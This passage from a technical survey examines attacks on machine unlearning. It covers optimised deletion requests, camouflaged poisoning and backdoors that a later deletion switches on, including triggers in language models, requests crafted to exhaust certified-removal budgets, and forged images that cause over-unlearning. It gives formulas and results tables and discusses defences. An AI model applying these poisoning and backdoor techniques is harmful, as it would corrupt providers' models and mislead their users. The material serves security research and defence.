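$$\frac{2L}{M}\cdot\frac{n_f}{N}.$$

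For ten images out of 50,000, the second factor is 1/5,000. Neural networks don't meet the conditions, so the bound is only suggestive for them. Gradient ascent has no comparable limit, because its step size does not shrink when the request covers a smaller share of the data.

### Choosing data to change one prediction

Exact unlearning looks safe against an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. Zhao, Qian and colleagues studied a narrower goal, making the model misclassify a particular test item, in some runs as a class the attacker chose. In their *static* attack, the attacker submits all the requests at once.

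The attacker has access to some of the training items and has to decide, for each one, whether to request its deletion. With 100 items there are already $2^{100}$ possible requests, too many to try. A yes-or-no variable also has no gradient to follow. Zhao, Qian and colleagues therefore give each item $p$ a number $\omega_p$ between 0 and 1 and pass it through a smooth switch:

$$s(\omega_p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(2\omega_p-1)}}.$$

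The constant $\varphi$ sets how sharp the switch is. With $\varphi=10$, a value of 0.4 becomes about 0.12 and a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.88, so most items end up close to "keep" or "delete" while the function stays differentiable. For an unlearning method that uses second derivatives, the model after a full deletion request is then approximately

$$\theta_u=\theta^*+H^{-1}\sum_p s(\omega_p)\,\nabla \ell(z_p;\theta^*),$$

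where $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $\ell(z_p;\theta^*)$ is the loss on item $z_p$, and $H$ is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The attacker works out how a small change in each $\omega_p$ would affect the prediction under attack, adjusts all of them together, and finally requests the deletion of every item with a value of at least 0.5.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the model assigned the test item to the attacker's chosen class. Diabetes is a dataset of health survey responses. For the random columns, the researchers picked the items to delete at random.

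| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, optimised | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| Amnesiac | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |
| SISA | 47% | 74% | 13% | 67% |

The first four methods are approximate. SISA is exact, and the attack still worked on it two times out of three on CIFAR-10. This limits the security advantage of exact methods, because when the items are genuine, correct retraining produces the model the attacker wanted. The Diabetes result for SISA is weaker evidence than it looks, because random deletions already succeeded 47% of the time. Optimising the deletions added 27 percentage points there, compared with 54 on CIFAR-10.

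It is less clear how precise these attacks are. Zhao, Qian and colleagues took successful requests and checked their effect on groups of up to 50 test items similar to the original target. With amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 85% of a group of 50. But the requests also heavily affected random groups of test items, though somewhat less than the similar ones. This suggests that some of the requests pushed the model towards the chosen class in general, which a provider would notice more easily than one wrong answer.

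The requests may also have to be large. In one set of runs, the researchers deleted between 1% (500 images) and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and between 5% and 25% of the Diabetes data. A company that supplied a whole batch of data could request 500 deletions, but few individuals could. Deletions of these sizes had a large effect when the examples were well chosen, but little effect when they were picked at random from the same class.

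An attacker may not need access to the real model. Zhao, Qian and colleagues optimised requests on one image classifier and submitted them to another with a different architecture, this time counting any wrong class as a success. The attack succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases. On the Diabetes dataset, requests prepared for one approximate unlearning method also worked against others at least 88% of the time.

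Even unoptimised deletions can do harm if they all come from one group of people. Zhao, Qian and colleagues deleted random records of white defendants from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. White defendants were the smaller group in the experiment, and deleting their records increased unfair treatment between the groups on two standard measures. Many sincere privacy requests from one community could have the same effect, and retraining would not prevent it because the data would still be missing. A loss of security may also not show up in accuracy. In a later paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2024), Zhao, Qian and colleagues argue that unlearning can make a model easier to fool with altered inputs.

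### Picking the moment

Requests normally reach a provider one at a time, and the *sequential* attack of Zhao, Qian and colleagues exploits this. The attacker watches a stream of requests to add, delete or modify data and must decide immediately whether to interfere with each one. Because interfering with every request would be conspicuous, the attacker tries to bring the model close to a target model produced by a static attack while interfering as rarely as possible.

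They treat this as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the attacker sees the current weights and the incoming request. A policy network then outputs a possible alteration and a probability, and the attacker makes the alteration if the probability is at least 0.5. The penalty for each step is the distance between the updated model and the target model, plus an extra penalty if the attacker interferes. The attacker doesn't know which requests will come next, so the policy learns from those that have already arrived.

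Over 300 requests, the attack steadily moved the model towards its target on three datasets, one of them synthetic, while random interference did not. The learned policy altered only some of the requests but came close to the result of attacking every one.

However, this attacker does more than select. They can turn someone else's deletion request into a modification, so that a slightly altered copy of the item stays in the training data. An attacker who can file only their own requests cannot do this. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who submits unaltered items and chooses only when to submit them.

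### Removing one class to damage another

An attacker who can have a whole class deleted needs far less optimisation. *ROKA* (Shin, Tapia and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a defence, describes an *indirect unlearning attack*, in which the attacker asks the provider to forget one class in order to make the model fail on a different one.

To choose which class to have deleted, the attacker first trains substitute models with the same architecture as the target on whatever training data is available. The attacker then unlearns one class at a time from a substitute until its accuracy on that class is close to zero, and each time checks its accuracy on the class under attack. Shin and colleagues counted a class as useful if removing it cut accuracy on the class under attack by more than 25%. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the class whose removal did the most damage.

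One experiment applied gradient ascent to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how removing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes affects the others. Removing "cat" cut accuracy on "dog" by almost 60%, and the model increasingly labeled dogs as horses. Removing "truck" cut accuracy on frogs, ships, cats, birds and deer by between 25% and 58%. A few classes seemed to improve, but this was partly because the model had begun to use their labels for other things, and a model that answers "horse" more often also labels more of the actual horses correctly.

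The collateral damage was often easy to notice. After the model unlearned "ship", the share of all images it labelled "airplane" rose from 8.7% to 58.3%. Only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show airplanes, so at least 48% of the labels must have been wrong. To damage one class without being noticed, an attacker would need a pair of classes with much less obvious side effects.

The attack also assumes that a provider would delete a whole class at a stranger's request. No privacy law gives anyone the right to have a general class such as "cat" deleted. Face recognition is a more plausible case. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) points out that each person's face is its own class there, and that a user who leaves the service may ask for its removal. But an attacker can normally request the removal of only their own face, so the search through substitute models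 helps only if the attacker has many accomplices, can impersonate other people, or happens to have the right face.

Shin and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical home security system that lets an intruder in after forgetting an unrelated person. Lower accuracy alone would not cause this, because a system that did not recognise the intruder at all would keep him out. It would have to mistake him for someone with permission to enter.

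The experiment is limited as evidence about genuine requests for two further reasons. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the web, so the CIFAR-10 cats served as samples of a category more than as particular training items to delete. The researchers also found the damaging pairs on the CLIP model itself, so the experiment shows that the damage occurs but not how reliably a substitute model would predict it. The transfer results of Zhao, Qian and colleagues make such predictions plausible, but those results are for requests to delete individual items.

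### Hard to forget, harmful to forget

Some researchers have looked for the genuine forget sets that are hardest for an algorithm to unlearn. A set that is hard to forget can still be harmless to remove, so their results are not necessarily a guide for attackers.

Fan and colleagues search for the *worst-case forget set*, the set of a given size whose influence is hardest to erase. Their procedure alternates between unlearning the current candidate set and adjusting the selection so that the unlearned model has the lowest possible loss on the items it was supposed to forget. As in the static attack, each item has a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and the items with the highest numbers form the final set. The attacker's objective includes only the forget set, so the search does not reward damage to the retain set.

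On CIFAR-10, the worst-case forget set that Fan and colleagues found consisted of very ordinary images. When they retrained the classifier without this 10% of the data, it still labelled all of those images correctly because it had learned all it needed from the others. When they removed a random 10% instead, the retrained classifier mislabelled 5.3% of the removed images. By the usual definition of unlearning, the worst-case set contained hardly anything to forget.

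The next table shows how unlearning affected the rest of what the model had learned. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on retain examples and diverge from them on forget examples. The last three methods in the table give the forget examples new labels.

| Method | Retain accuracy, random set | Retain accuracy, worst-case set | Test accuracy, random set | Test accuracy, worst-case set |
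|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 97.5% | 97.6% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| SCRUB | 88.3% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 92.8% |
| Random labels | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Boundary expanding | 98.8% | 81.4% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| Boundary shrinking | 94.3% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 72.1% |

Removing the hardest set to forget did slightly less harm than removing a random set with retraining, and much less harm with SCRUB. SCRUB's retain accuracy also had a standard deviation of almost 20 points across ten random sets. An attacker looking for damage would do better to search among random sets than to request removal of the hardest one.

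Boundary expanding and boundary shrinking are the exceptions, and cross-entropy loss partly explains why. If a classifier is almost certain of an image's correct label, the gradient for that label is close to zero, so a first step of gradient ascent hardly moves the weights. Training on a wrong label for the same image instead makes the gradient about as large as it can be. Ordinary images, which the model labels most confidently, therefore produce the largest updates when they are relabelled. But the random-label method also uses wrong labels and lost almost nothing, so relabelling cannot be the whole cause.

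### Does entanglement predict the damage?

A more promising guide to harm is how closely the forget set resembles the retain set inside the model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, call this *entanglement*. They take each item's *embedding* $\phi$, the list of numbers with which the network represents it just before the final layer, and calculate

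$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r}(\phi_i-\mu_r)^2+\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{j\in D_f}(\phi_j-\mu_f)^2}{\frac12\left[(\mu_r-\mu)^2+(\mu_f-\mu)^2\right]}.$$

Here $\mu_r$, $\mu_f$ and $\mu$ are the average embeddings of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The numerator measures how spread out the retain and forget sets are, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. The score is high when both sets are widely spread around nearly the same centre.

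Researchers built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement and found that unlearning worked less well as entanglement rose. Their score, called *tug-of-war*, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each of the forget set, the retain set and the test data, they took 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the two models. The score is the product of these three numbers, so a perfect match scores 1.

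This score doesn't separate collateral damage from errors in forgetting. A model that is 20 points off on the forget set and exact everywhere else has no collateral damage and scores 0.80. A model that has forgotten exactly the right amount but has collateral damage, being 10 points off on the retain set and 11 points off on test data, also scores 0.80.

On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent scored 0.929 on the set with low entanglement and 0.766 on the one with high entanglement. The original model's score also fell, from 0.944 to 0.759, with no unlearning. Leaving a model alone cannot damage it, so that drop means that the highly entangled set needed more forgetting. The score for random labels fell much further, from 0.767 to 0.443. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues suggest that when two images are close neighbours in the model's representation, forcing a wrong label on one also changes the prediction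 for the other.

Part of the trend may come from *memorisation*, the researchers' second measure of difficulty. An item's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained with the item labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If the score is near zero, there is almost nothing to unlearn. The average score was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set and 0.39 in the high-entanglement set, so the sets differed in memorisation as well as entanglement. The researchers regard the two properties as distinct because sets grouped by memorisation were all highly entangled.

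They also found that the best method depends on the items. Relabelling worked well on highly memorised images and badly on the rest, where it removed too much. Their system, RUM, splits a request by memorisation and treats each part separately. On CIFAR-10, the best version left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned the model for the middle third and relabelled the most memorised third. It scored 0.965, while the best single method applied to the whole request scored 0.849. If a provider does nothing for redundant items, an attacker can't use them to change the weights. Computing the true memorisation scores takes a lot of compute, a drawback that *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) also raises, but the model's average confidence during training is a substitute that takes little compute.

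In language models, entanglement can even make facts easier to erase. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores facts by the strength of their connections to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the relationship reversed in all eight combinations of model and subject, to between −0.14 and −0.25. The paper attributes this to connected facts sharing weights, so that each step against one also affects the others. The reversed correlations are weak, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation. The relationship stayed positive with another unlearning method, so whether entangled facts are hard to forget depends on the algorithm.

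The clearest evidence about harm comes from an experiment that kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each model, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. For a share of the training steps, ranging from none in one model to all in another, biology articles could change only those weights, and the researchers turned those weights off for some of the other articles. The larger the share, the more the model separated biology from everything else.

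They then made all six models forget biology and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, which the tug-of-war score doesn't hold fixed. With RMU and with a weighted form of gradient ascent, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on retain data, it rose about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training may have changed other properties of the models, but differences in the data or the algorithm cannot explain the result.

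An attacker has to look for entangled items in the model as it is. The same experiment suggests where such a request would do damage. Wybitul and colleagues found more damage in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in the rest of the encyclopedia. These subjects are close to biology, and the unlearning methods had no examples from them to protect.

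## What if the attacker also supplied some of the training data?

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called *camouflaged poisoning*. Before training, the attacker contributes *poison* items, which would make the model misclassify a particular image, and *camouflage* items, which cancel the effect of the poison. The model trained on all the data behaves normally. Later, the attacker asks the provider to delete the camouflage items, and once the provider does, the poison takes effect.

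The delay lets the attack get past any tests the provider runs before release, and the attacker can choose when it takes effect. Di and colleagues imagine a social media filter that starts allowing a damaging picture of a politician just before an election. The deletion request is also genuine, and it passes a membership check because the attacker altered the items before training, so they match the provider's own copies exactly.

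### Two contributions that cancel

A classifier with only two weights, $w=(w_1,w_2)$, is enough to show how this works. It labels an item $x$ as $+1$ if the score $w^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ if the score is negative. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\sum_i y_i\,w^\top x_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of item $x_i$. The first term keeps the weights small and the second rewards correct answers. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w=\sum_i y_i x_i$, so each item simply adds its own numbers to the weights, with the sign of its label.

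Suppose the clean data add up to $(10,1)$, and the attacker targets an image $(0,1)$ whose true label is $+1$. The attacker contributes a poison item $(0,3)$ labelled $-1$ and a camouflage item $(0,3)$ labelled $+1$.

| Training data | Weights | Score of the target (0, 1) | Score of an ordinary image (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | (10, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| Clean data, poison and camouflage | (10, 1) | 1 | 10 |
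| After deletion of the camouflage | (10, −2) | −2 | 10 |

After the deletion, the classifier misclassifies the target and still scores the ordinary image exactly as before. Exact unlearning does not help, because the retain set $D_r$ includes the poison, so the ideal output $A(D_r)$ is the harmful model in the last row. An approximate method proven to stay close to $A(D_r)$ would also end up close to that model.

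Di and colleagues show that, for a linear loss like this one, the attacker can cancel any poison set by adding a copy of it with the labels reversed. A provider could easily block this by discarding every image that appears with both labels, so their main attack leaves all the labels correct.

### Camouflage with correct labels

Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_t$ its true class and $a$ the class the attacker wants the model to choose. The attacker takes $P$ images that really belong to class $a$ and adds a faint pattern $\delta_i$ to each, chosen so that

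$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,a;\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,\,a;\theta).$$

The left side is the average gradient of the altered images, and the right side is the gradient the model would get from the target image with the wrong label. Training on the altered images therefore moves the weights roughly as if the provider had trained on the mislabelled target. The camouflage uses the same formula with $y_t$ in place of $a$, and starts from images that belong to the target's true class.

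The match would ideally hold for all weights, but that is too hard to compute, so Di and colleagues match the direction of the gradients at a single set of weights. They take these weights from a model trained on clean data when making the poison, and from a model trained on clean data plus the poison when making the camouflage. They change no pixel by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels, and the altered images look nearly identical to the originals.

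The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 300 poison and 300 camouflage images, each group making up 0.6% of the training set. An attack counted as successful only if the model classified the target correctly before the deletion and incorrectly after it.

| Model | Runs in which the poison worked | Runs in which the camouflage also hid it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
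| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

After the deletion, all six models' accuracy on ordinary test images was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Five runs per model are too few to rank the architectures, but they show that hiding the poison was often harder than making it work. With too little camouflage, the error is visible from the start. On ResNet-18, camouflage equal to 1% of the data hid the poison in 80% of runs when the poison was also 1% of the data, but in only 20% when the poison was 2%.

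The attacker had to alter a much bigger share of the training data when the images were larger. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, that share was about 13%, and the complete attack worked in roughly 20% to 38% of runs. Accuracy shifted by up to seven points, which a provider might notice.

Di and colleagues argue that low success rates offer little protection, since an attacker can test the attack privately and submit only a version that worked. Ten tries with a 20% chance each give an almost 90% chance of at least one success. This argument assumes that the private tests predict what happens on the provider's model, and the main experiments gave the attacker the model's architecture and the ability to compute its gradients. The attack also worked when it was developed on one architecture and used on another, but each pair of architectures was tested in only three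 runs.

The one test with approximate unlearning is weak evidence. Di and colleagues used amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the weight updates from every training batch that contained a deleted item. The attack worked in two of five runs, but accuracy was only 72% to 77% (compared with 91% for the clean model) and was already that low before the deletion.

### Triggers that a deletion switches on

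Camouflaged poisoning changes the model's answer for one image, whereas a *backdoor* affects any input that contains the attacker's *trigger*, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) was an early attempt to hide a backdoor until a deletion request. Huang, Mao and Zhong improved on its results in *UBA-Inf* (2024). In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they planted 400 images with the trigger and 200 camouflage images.

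In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also required every planted image to keep its correct label. They planted about 500 trigger images and 1,500 camouflage images in CIFAR-10, then deleted 250 of the camouflage images. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in each study. PUMA and GBU are approximate methods, and the first-order method is gradient ascent.

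| Study | Unlearning method | Trigger success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBA-Inf | Full retraining | 21.9% → 100% | 93.3% → 93.5% |
| UBA-Inf | SISA, 3 shards | 12.3% → 100% | 90.8% → 90.7% |
| UBA-Inf | PUMA | 21.9% → 80.4% | 93.3% → 89.5% |
| UBA-Inf | GBU | 21.9% → 83.6% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Benign on Label | SISA, 2 shards | 8.9% → 89.0% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
| Benign on Label | PUMA | 13.7% → 87.0% | 93.4% → 80.8% |
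| Benign on Label | First-order | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |

The exact methods released the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Approximate methods lowered accuracy by as much as 13 points. A provider would notice that drop but might not suspect an attack, because deleting the same number of clean images lowered accuracy by a similar amount in experiments by Zhao, Li and colleagues.

An ordinary backdoor gradually fades if the provider keeps training the model on new data. Huang, Mao and Zhong report that a backdoor activated by deletion lasted about four times as long.

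Other attacks need less knowledge of the model or apply to other kinds of training. The attacker in *ReVeil* (2025) prepares both sets of images without any access to the provider's model. *BadFU* (2025) extends the attack to federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only the resulting updates. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that learn how to act from recorded behaviour. The poison recordings pair the trigger with bad actions and high rewards, while the camouflage recordings pair it with good actions and equally high rewards. The camouflage did not always hide the attack, and in one simulated control task the trigger reduced performance by 26% before any deletion.

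It is less clear how well camouflaged poisoning would work on language models. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a related attack in which the attacker poisons part of the forget set. The model then seems to have forgotten the material, but reproduces it whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. That attack undoes a deletion, whereas camouflaged poisoning needs the deletion to succeed. Since unlearning in language models often only suppresses answers, it might not activate the poison as reliably as retraining does.

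### Deletions that use up a budget

Planted data can also make deletion require more computation. The clearest example is an attack on *certified removal*, a method with a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which works on linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, and on the last layer of a neural network if nothing has to be deleted from the layers below.

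Deleting an item upsets the balance of gradients that training reached at its minimum, and the provider restores that balance approximately with one Newton step:

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta .$$

Here $w^*$ are the trained weights, $\Delta$ is the gradient of the deleted item's loss, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the step produces the same weights as retraining. Otherwise a small gradient remains, and its direction could reveal something about the deleted item.

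To hide this remainder, the provider adds a random linear term to the loss before training, which shifts the minimum by an unpredictable amount. Noise of a given size can hide only a limited error, so the provider also calculates an upper bound on the error from each deletion and keeps a running total $\beta$. The provider retrains from scratch, and resets the total to zero, as soon as

$$\beta>\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}},$$

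where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how closely the result must resemble a retrained model. With $\sigma=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the budget is about 2.28.

Removal can be much faster than retraining. For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6 seconds. For a classifier that recognises scenes in photographs, the provider could make more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but the settings that allowed this lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that in high dimensions, deleting even one item requires at least two Newton steps because one is not accurate enough.

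Deleting some items uses much more of the budget than deleting others. The bound for one deletion grows with the square of the length of the Newton step, so an item that pulled the weights further uses more. Guo and colleagues found that, among digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s used the most. The bound is also far larger than the true error, so the provider often retrains unnecessarily.

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, designed training items to make deletion take as much computation as possible. Their attacker starts with ordinary images, keeps the labels, and adjusts the pixels step by step to lengthen the Newton step that deletion requires. The total change to each image was at most 5% of the largest possible change. The attacker then requests the deletion of these items one at a time. In the next table, HAR is a dataset of movement sensor readings, and the middle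 columns give the average number of deletions the provider could handle before it had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary items | Crafted items | Accuracy without → with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 86.7% → 86.7% |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 95.4% → 95.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 75.6% → 75.6% |
| HAR | 42.2 | 8.95 | 83.8% → 83.6% |

On the 3s and 8s, an ordinary deletion used less than 1% of the budget on average, while a crafted one used more than 10%. The crafted items never made up more than 1% of the training data. An attacker without the provider's data did just as well by crafting the items using similar data.

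The attack increases computing time but hardly changes accuracy. Over 500 deletions of crafted 3s and 8s, the provider had to retrain after 7.7% of requests, compared with 0.66% for ordinary ones. Using the timings of Guo and colleagues as a rough guide, this raises the average time per deletion from about 0.14 seconds to 1.2 seconds, which is roughly nine times as long but still far less than retraining every time.

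A provider can make the model less sensitive to individual items by penalising large weights more strongly. A tenfold stronger penalty let the provider handle 512 crafted deletions before retraining, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The provider could also reject very influential items, but this would exclude unusual legitimate ones, such as oddly written digits. Methods with a fixed running time avoid the extra computation, but Marchant and colleagues warn that crafted items might then prevent them from erasing the data properly.

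### What the attacker needs

An attacker could plausibly get a few hundred items into the training data when a company collects data from the public or the web. This is harder when the company buys a curated collection. A few hundred items would also be a much smaller share of a large modern dataset than of CIFAR-10. Di and colleagues altered images already in the dataset instead of adding new ones, although they expect this to make little difference.

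The planted items must also survive data cleaning, and tests suggest they often would. On four image datasets, two common filters caught about 10% of the trigger images in UBA-Inf, and a third caught at most about 30%. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) planted images that were harmless on their own but unusually informative, and none of the passive detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests found them. Di and colleagues acknowledge, however, that other researchers later found defences against the poisoning method they borrowed, which might also stop their own attack.

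Cleaning the model after a deletion is more promising than cleaning it before. When Huang, Mao and Zhong fine-tuned a retrained CIFAR-10 model, the success rate of a simple trigger dropped from 100% to about 10%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. But a stealthier trigger still worked 90% of the time. Fine-tuning before the deletion did not prevent later activation, so a provider would have to fine-tune again after every deletion. In 2026 experiments, Zhao, Li and colleagues removed neurons that clean images rarely activate, but they had to remove so many to stop the backdoor that ordinary accuracy fell sharply.

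For language models, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one known trigger can weaken others the provider does not know about. This worked across six models when the triggers had similar effects on the models' internal activity. The triggers in that study were already active, so it is unclear whether this training would remove a trigger still hidden by camouflage.

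A provider that discovers the attack may find only some of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that retraining without the identified items removed only 40.68% of the poison, because the model relearned the trigger from the poisoned items that remained. A method that adjusted the existing weights removed 93.72%.

Finally, the attack works only if the provider deletes the camouflage and keeps the poison. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that their attack is impossible if contributors must withdraw either everything they submitted or nothing, because the poison would be deleted too. An attacker could get around that rule by submitting the two sets from different accounts. The rule would also prevent honest people from deleting one photograph and leaving the rest.

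## How much harm can forged images do?

After a model is trained, an attacker can alter their own images or make up new ones and submit those as the data to forget, without having planted anything before training. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described this threat to companies that run models for other people and named it over-unlearning.

In their setting, a developer trains an image classifier and hands it to a cloud company, which answers queries and handles deletion requests. The cloud company has a test set but no training data, so anyone who wants an image forgotten has to upload it. The attacker contributed images to the training set but uploads altered versions of them when requesting deletion. Like any other customer, the attacker sees only the model's class probabilities.

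Hu and colleagues measure over-unlearning by comparing the effect of an altered request with that of an unaltered one. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of dogs, and 88% after it unlearns a tenth of its dog photographs. If it recognises only 80% after unlearning altered copies of the same photographs instead, the alterations have lowered its accuracy on dogs by another eight points.

### Blending and pushing

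The simpler of their two methods, *blending*, mixes in a picture from a class that the attacker wants to damage:

$$x'=(1-r)\,x+r\,x_b .$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's own image, $x_b$ is the other picture, and $r$ is the share of $x_b$ in the mixture. The attacker submits the mixture with the label the model gives it, so the label looks normal.

Blending two pictures into each forged image did little harm. When a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearned 400 airplane images that were each half cat, its accuracy on cats fell 1.4 points further than after an honest request. With 2,000 such images, the extra loss was 8.1 points. When the 2,000 images were only 30% cat, which makes the cat harder to see, the extra loss was 2.8 points, and the same treatment with birds, horses or ships caused an extra loss of at most 0.2 points. Blending had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, or on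 STL-10, which has ten classes of larger pictures.

*Pushing* moves an image towards the model's decision boundary, where a slight further change would change the predicted class. Hu and colleagues argue that such images are more informative because the model classifies them with less confidence. A more direct explanation is that images the model classifies correctly with high confidence have gradients close to zero. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence and about 0.5 at a boundary between two classes. A method that reverses the image's gradient will therefore usually move the weights much further if the image has been pushed. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in language models, where answers that already have low probability can still produce large gradients.

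The attacker can find the boundary without the weights. They alter a pixel slightly, query the model, see how the probabilities change, and use many such measurements to estimate which alterations will flip the prediction. In Pushing-I, the attacker submits the last version of the image that the model labels correctly, and in Pushing-II, the first version it gets wrong. The altered images averaged about 0.97 on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

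Hu and colleagues tested two unlearning methods that need only the uploaded images. One undoes each image's influence and replaces it with the influence of a random-noise image. The other fine-tunes the model on the uploaded images with random wrong labels. They report that pushing worked against both, but most of their results are for the first method. The next table, also for the first method, shows accuracy on all test images after the model unlearned part of one class.

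| Dataset, accuracy before unlearning | Share of the class unlearned | Honest request | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 79.8% | 10% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 79.8% | 50% | 78.7% | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 51.1% | 10% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 51.1% | 50% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| STL-10, 56.6% | 10% | 56.6% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| STL-10, 56.6% | 50% | 50.2% | 49.5% | 32.8% |

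Most of the damage from the smaller CIFAR-10 request fell on airplanes, the class that the altered images came from. Accuracy on airplanes was originally 87.8%, and it was 81.7% after an honest request and about 29.5% after pushing. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so this extra loss of 52 points accounts for 5.2 of the 5.8 points lost overall. The larger request left the model recognising only about 2% of airplanes. It must also have damaged other classes, because overall accuracy fell by about twelve points, and getting every airplane wrong would lower it by at most ten.

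The CIFAR-100 results look harmless for the same reason. Each class is 1% of the test set, so a provider that watches only overall accuracy would hardly notice if the model stopped recognising one. In a separate run, Hu and colleagues pushed 200 apple images towards "sweet pepper". The model had originally labelled 71 test apples correctly. It still recognised 54 of them after an honest request, but after Pushing-I it recognised only two and labelled 41 as sweet peppers.

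Steering the errors this way took a large request. The original CIFAR-10 model labelled 878 test airplanes correctly. After it unlearned 2,000 airplanes pushed towards "cat", it labelled 378 of those 878 as cats, compared with five after an honest request of the same size. When the forged request contained only 400 images, it labelled 25 as cats.

These are big requests for one person to make, and the classifiers were not very accurate to begin with. Pushing also worked less well on a ResNet, where 400 altered airplane images lowered overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points. However, the attacker's limited access is realistic. They only query the deployed model and never have to see how unlearning changes it.

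### Searching for the most harmful images

Pushing makes an image influential but doesn't account for how that affects the rest of the model. Huang and colleagues optimise the damage directly. Their attacker starts with real training images, simulates the unlearning, measures the resulting loss on the retain set, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The request is forged even when the images look unchanged.

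Consider one step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. If $X$ stands for the pixels of all the submitted images, the weights after unlearning are

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(X;\theta),$$

and the attacker wants to maximise $L_r(\theta')$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_X L_r(\theta')=\eta\,\nabla_X\!\left[v^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_f(X;\theta)\right],\qquad v=\nabla_\theta L_r(\theta').$$

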